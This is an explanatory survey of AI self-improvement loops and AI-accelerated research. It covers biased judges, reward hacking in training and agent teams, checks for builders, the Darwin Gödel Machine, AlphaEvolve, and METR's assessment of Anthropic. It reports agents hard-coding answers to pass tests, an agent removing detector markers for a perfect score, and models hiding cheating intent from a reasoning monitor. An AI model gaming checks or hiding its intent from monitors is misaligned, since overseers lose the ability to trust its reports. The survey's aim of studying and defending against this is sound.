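Separating favouritism from luck requires different judges to score the same fixed answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Revealing the names reduced the bias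 slightly, so hiding them does not solve the problem. The other judges were models rather than doctors, and the study doesn't show whether the bias grows over rounds of revision.

Some models accept their own output less often than other models do. In *RefusalBench* (2025), Claude-4-Sonnet accepted 88% of its own test questions, while other models accepted 97% of them. GPT-4o showed the opposite bias, accepting 100% of its own questions while other models accepted 92%. A builder therefore has to measure the bias for each model and task.

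A judge from another company avoids direct self-preference and the preference for related models that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. It may still prefer machine writing in general. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, while a Qwen judge rated them far below GPT-5.2's.

### Training against a judge

Training can build a judge's errors into the model's weights. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking its answers against checklists. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model on a separate medical test. The score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%, while the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. In a similar run on science questions, the score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%.

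A stricter judge would explain a constant gap between the two scores, but not why one fell while the other rose. Claude's errors might have changed as the model's style changed. But the answers also became more uniform and template-like, which suggests the model had learned shortcuts.

Removing a random 30% to 50% of the checklist items from each training step made the shortcuts less reliable. Removing half of the items reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4.

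### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

Agents can also learn an exploit by reading about it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly using GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing special code to pass a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote such code anyway.

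When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' programs, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" or "rejected" based on the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents who saw it from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read a line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater. Agents apparently took the acceptance label as permission, but rejected code still showed them how to pass.

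Some of these agents might have cheated anyway. When agents saw no cheat, the share that cheated ranged from zero to 44%, depending on the model's instructions and the set-up. One sentence saying that programs would be accepted if they passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the experiments used programming problems with a faulty test, so they don't show how often a first cheat would arise in ordinary work.

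Rejected attempts stored in a shared memory may contain instructions for cheating. Removing these attempts seems sensible, although Vaid did not test this. Some indirect evidence suggests that a fresh start helps. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%.

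After a teammate's warning, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when it was already recorded as accepted. Hidden tests should therefore run before a result is accepted, rather than in a later audit.

### Checks a builder can run

**A held-out judge** scores the loop's output but never influences it. It should come from a different model family and be given only the finished answer. It catches shortcuts that work only on the loop's own judge, but misses errors both judges share, including errors in a shared checklist.

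In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using a strong judge that scored answers against checklists. They then had three frontier models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when given the checklists, but preferred the original model's on 78% when judging without them. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded including something, and the trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims. A held-out judge should therefore sometimes score without the checklist.

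Testing on new questions is a separate safeguard that shows whether a loop has memorised its test cases, but not whether it has learned to exploit the judge's preferences. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a loop that rewrote an agent's instructions to include vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The judge's pass rate for the agent's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. The judge could have made the same mistake on new questions.

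Wahi also recommends including a test case that no honest agent can pass. In one set of 47 cases, agents scored 100% because they had found stored copies of the expected answers. To pass one of the cases, an agent had to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, so the perfect score revealed the cheating. Agents without access to the stored answers scored 68.1%.

To check whether a loop improves quality, human raters might compare the first draft with the drafts from rounds one, three and five, without knowing which is which. Choosing the rounds beforehand prevents the builder from reporting only the best one. Human ratings catch errors that models share, such as a preference for machine-written text. But with 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the test will miss small gains.

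Raters can also miss well-hidden mistakes, as readers of summaries often did in OpenAI's critique experiment. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a study in which training on human preferences made models better at persuading people to accept wrong answers. When a task has factual content, raters need the time and knowledge to check it.

**A log of how often the loop acts** should record every revision, rejection, retry and parsing error, along with the scores before and after. It would expose a loop like the Reflexion run that never retried. It could also have exposed an early failure in one of Wahi's systems, where a model replaced a judge's scoring instructions with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, so the program silently recorded a middle score of 3 each time. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted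 the broken instructions.

A log can't show whether the changes were good. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents reviewed their own research ideas and revised those that scored too low. For two of the agents, the scores rose by two to three points on average. Some of that rise could be luck, because an idea with an unusually low score will tend to score higher next time even if nobody changes it.

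Setting a stopping rule in advance prevents a builder from continuing until some score looks good. The simplest rule is a fixed number of rounds. Another is to stop when the held-out judge's score has fallen at two checks in a row and return to the best earlier version.

The loop's own score is a poor guide to when to stop. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main training runs, that score was highest at or near the last checkpoint. In the runs with the weaker judge, the outside panel's score had peaked much earlier. A rule based on the held-out judge would have stopped those runs in time, but it would also stop a run whose quality falls before recovering. Once a builder uses the held-out judge to choose a version, luck also inflates that judge's score for the chosen version, so the final evaluation needs new questions and preferably another judge.

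### When the score stands for honesty or safety

Jaiswal (2026) points out in *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* that an agent may know more about its actions and intermediate results than its evaluator does. If an agent runs ten experiments and reports only the one that worked, every sentence in its report can be true, and an evaluator judging its honesty from the report alone would not see the other nine.

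Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are deceptive, and a judge catches 90 of them without flagging any honest ones. The loop then trains on the other 910 answers. If the next model reproduces that mix, about 1% of its answers will be deceptive, down from 10%. But if the judge always misses the same kinds of deception, it will rate all of the new model's answers honest, and will keep doing so even if the remaining deception becomes more common.

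Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong optimization pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. A developer who plans to rely on a monitor after release therefore has a strong reason to keep it out of training.

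Mahmoud and colleagues note that a model can also satisfy safety items on a checklist by adding standard disclaimers while leaving any dangerous advice in place. When a model judges its own work, slightly wrong values may affect both its writing and its grading. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests for this risk in several training methods, including self-refinement and self-rewarding.

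Manual audits and comparisons between judges still help. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) studied a loop that edits sensitive information out of answers, with GPT-5 as the main judge. It audited 400 of the judgments by hand and compared GPT-5 with other judges. The audit found high agreement, and GPT-5 often reported smaller improvements than weaker judges did. Such an audit works when a person can recognise a leak by reading the answer. To check whether an agent has described its work honestly, the auditor also needs a record of what the agent did.

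## Using models to do the research that improves models

Self-Refine, STaR and R-Zero follow fixed procedures that people wrote. Models now also do some of the research that produces better procedures. If this makes the next model arrive sooner or turn out better, the feedback that Good described in 1965 has begun. Small systems that rewrite code show such a loop most clearly, because researchers can remove one part at a time and measure the effect.

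### An agent that rewrites its own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof that each change will help. Nobody can supply one for a real programming agent, so Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and some ordinary code that lets it run commands and edit files. The system keeps an archive of working agents and repeats four steps:

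1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes a change to the agent's code.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the change.
4. The system tests the new agent on a few programming tasks, then on more if it does well. An agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

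The starting agent solved 20% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems to fix in real software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 per round. The useful changes included viewing part of a file instead of all of it, and making several attempts at a fix and choosing the best.

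The researchers also ran the system with parts removed. When each agent built on the latest version, with no archive of earlier ones, the score reached only 23%. When the original agent made all the edits, the score reached 39%, so about 19 of the 30 points gained didn't depend on agents editing themselves. The other 11 points suggest that agents that got better at programming also got better at improving agents, but the runs are expensive, so it is hard to repeat them often enough to be sure.

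The researchers asked the system to reduce false claims about tools, such as an agent reporting tests that it had never run. One agent cheated by removing the markers that the detector relied on, so the detector found no false claims and gave it a perfect score.

The loop improved the code around a language model that somebody else had trained. The model's weights stayed fixed, and the agents could not rewrite the benchmark or the rules for choosing parents.

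### Searching for better algorithms

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves algorithms instead of agents. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Alexander Novikov and colleagues describe a search that begins with a working program. A person marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that scores the result. The system gives Gemini models some earlier programs with their scores, and the models propose edits. The evaluator runs each new program, starting with tests that take little compute, so that it can discard bad programs before running more demanding tests. Good programs go into a database and appear in later prompts. The database also keeps varied programs so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

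| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the method known since 1969 |
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average |
| A matrix operation used in training Gemini | 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1% |

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the last result means that Gemini helped to shorten its own training. It also shows that a large speed-up in one operation can have little effect on total training time. If a 23% speed-up saved 1% of the total, the operation had taken only about 5% of the training time, and removing it altogether would have saved no more than that.

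DeepMind did not publish how much a run costs. A search may need thousands of candidate programs, and testing one can take around 100 hours of computing time. At that rate, 1,000 candidates would need 100,000 hours, although tests for many tasks take much less. The search never changed the evaluator, the goal or Gemini's weights. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains to Gemini as moderate and say each turn of this larger loop takes months.

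### Research tasks at OpenAI

When a laboratory uses AI to improve its models, the whole organisation is part of the loop. Nobody can rerun the organisation's work with one part removed, so researchers have to infer the effect of AI from records of its use and results.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. For every eight-hour workday of human labour, agents in the research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 workdays. By October the median had reached $2,400 a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). That would come to $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices.

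Spending can quadruple without research going any faster, but the November figures also include a measure of results. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

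A success rate of 46% does not save 46% of a researcher's time. Suppose a task would take three hours by hand. The researcher spends half an hour writing the request and checking the result, and has to start again if the agent fails:

| Agent's success rate | Average time the researcher spends, hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 | 1.1 times |
| 46% | 2.1 | 1.4 times |
| 79% | 1.1 | 2.7 times |

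The real saving may be larger, since a failed attempt can contain useful work and researchers can do something else while an agent runs. It may be smaller if checking takes longer or if researchers miss a faulty result.

The rates also depend on which tasks researchers hand over. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress if researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, and overstates it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents fail. In the September data, a language model classified the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents also did very little high-level planning, so people were still choosing what to work on.

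### More code is not the same as faster research

Anthropic has published figures that run from code to research judgment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026):

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of newly merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times as much |
| Staff members' estimates of their own output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, March 2026 | 4 times as much (median of 130 people) |
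| Speed-up that Claude achieved on a small training program | 3 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 |

The first two rows measure quantity. Engineers may be merging eight times as much code because Claude writes longer programs or does work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and it expects that the true gain was somewhat lower than the survey's fourfold estimate.

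The last row measures skill at a narrow research task, in which Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model while still passing a fixed set of checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. The 52-fold speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so it does not mean that Anthropic can train its products 52 times as fast.

Anthropic also let agents run their own research project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the supervised model did no better than the weak model alone, and 100% meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly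 to production-scale models.

A model's ability to choose the next step is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which knew how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model in November 2025. This sample favored the models because it included only moments at which the researcher was known to have chosen badly. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

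### Measuring speed with trials

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, described a trial in its *Progress Report* (2025) in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The tools dated from early 2025. By February 2026, METR had data suggesting that newer tools do save time, but its trial method had become unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. In a May 2026 review, METR gave little weight to an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, partly because of its experience with self-reported speedups. It also criticised the survey's sample size and framing.

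A newer study design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot on one task with a clear score. Because it compared two models, it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

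### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these figures measures how quickly the models themselves improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure this, using data from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and examined records of test results, training computation, staffing and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens but did not pay METR.

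METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score:

| Method | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
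|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The lower figure in the last row might mean that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. It might also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other developers do.

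METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the causes add together, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

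The timing has a rival explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and coding agents were too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's rate did not jump until late 2025, so each company may have had one similar jump from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic's coming later. METR partly agrees, as it thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration. METR's 80% applies to the later period, for which much of the evidence is secret.

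Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers. The material METR saw but could not describe included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computation between safety and other research. Readers therefore can't test the central conclusion and have to rely on METR's judgment. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague with no such conflict reviewed this person's work.

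Redaction can also hide differences in emphasis. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

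### Why eight times the code can mean twice the progress

Engineers merge eight times as much code, staff report four times the output, and the models improve about twice as fast. All three can be roughly true, because speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share a of the work becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

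$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/k}$$

A project might need 40 days of programming and 10 days of waiting for a training run. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, it takes 4 days, and the project takes 14 days instead of 50. That is only about 3.6 times faster, even though programming was 80% of the original time. Even instant programming would leave the 10-day wait, so the project can't become more than five times faster.

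| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once AI has sped up most of the work, extending it to the remaining parts matters more than making the fast parts faster. When AI covers 80% of the work, making that share instant instead of ten times faster adds little, because the other 20% still limits the overall speedup to 5 times. Extending coverage to 99% raises that limit to 100 times.

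By the same formula, Anthropic's figures are consistent if programming originally took 57% of research time. Making programming eight times faster, with nothing else changed, would then make research twice as fast. If the true gain in programming was smaller, as Anthropic suspects, doubling the speed of research would require that programming took a larger share of the time or that AI also sped up other work.

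As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became a bottleneck, so the company added an automatic reviewer. In a test on past changes, the reviewer found about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. This relieves the bottleneck, but it also means that AI does part of the checking that people used to do.

### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published this loss for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers could use the measure to set shared safety limits (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

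Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss data in an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Loss can also be expressed as perplexity, where a value of 3 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among three equally likely tokens. If the loss figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before February 2026 and 14% a year after it.

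This is good evidence that OpenAI's base models have recently improved faster at predicting its code, but it doesn't show why. Larger training runs, better data and better algorithms would all lower the loss, whether people or AI agents produced the improvements. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the blogger gw offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI speeding up the research. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power could have taken effect within a few months. If so, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it should flatten again.

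If OpenAI published how much computation it used to train each model, outsiders could estimate how much of the fall came from larger training runs. They would still need to know whether people or models found the other improvements.

Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do, because it is measured before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Kaplan (2026) made the same point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, when Anthropic published its loss curve in December.

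A sevenfold change in the loss trend therefore does not mean that OpenAI's products improve seven times as fast. Two broader capability measures show no similar break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, which a text-prediction test does not measure.

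### The dispute over pace

Twice the old speed could be a single jump or an early stage of something much faster. The difference depends on whether research gets harder more quickly than AI speeds it up. Suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each new generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. The table shows how long later generations take if each one also needs more research than the last:

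| Research needed, compared with the previous generation | Second generation, months | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 10.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| 1.5 times | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1.7 times | 13.6 | 15.4 | 17.5 |

In the top row, progress compounds, while in the bottom row it slows even though AI helps more each time. The numbers are invented, and nobody has published good measurements of the real values. A single doubling like the one METR estimated would fit any of the three rows.

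Those who expect fast feedback point out that forecasts have recently been too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The same article quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal trends and concluded that Claude would lead research there by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that trends measured on tasks people chose will also hold for the tasks they have kept for themselves.

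Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in November, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Pachocki also thinks that a similar burst of discoveries could come in the algorithms used to train models as early as 2027. The comparison with mathematics is strongest for parts of AI research that resemble mathematics or programming, where a loop can check an idea with little compute, and weaker for ideas whose value can only be seen in a large training run.

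Anthropic gives a different reason to expect faster research. Major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, it argues, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at this kind of work, so research could accelerate a great deal even if people continued to choose its direction. Faster programming can also ease other limits on research. For example, AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training saved computation that researchers could use for more experiments.

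Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation is 2040. He gave both estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November. He had argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that research needs both thinking and computing power for experiments, so greatly increasing one may achieve little if the other stays scarce.

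OpenAI's records suggest that computing power is scarce. In August the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the following week the number of processors assigned to them in one group of training workloads fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models, so they evidently had a backlog of experiments waiting for processors. Agents that propose ideas faster would add to that backlog unless they also got better at choosing which experiments to run.

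The evidence that AI can do research is weakest for choosing which ideas to pursue. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue, and people still decide which of them deserve a large training run. A bad decision can waste weeks of computation, even if agents wrote the code quickly.

METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR saw the internal data, so its finding is evidence against an early slowdown, but Anthropic redacted the details. Outsiders can't tell whether METR found that computing power was plentiful or that researchers were finding ways to learn more from each experiment.
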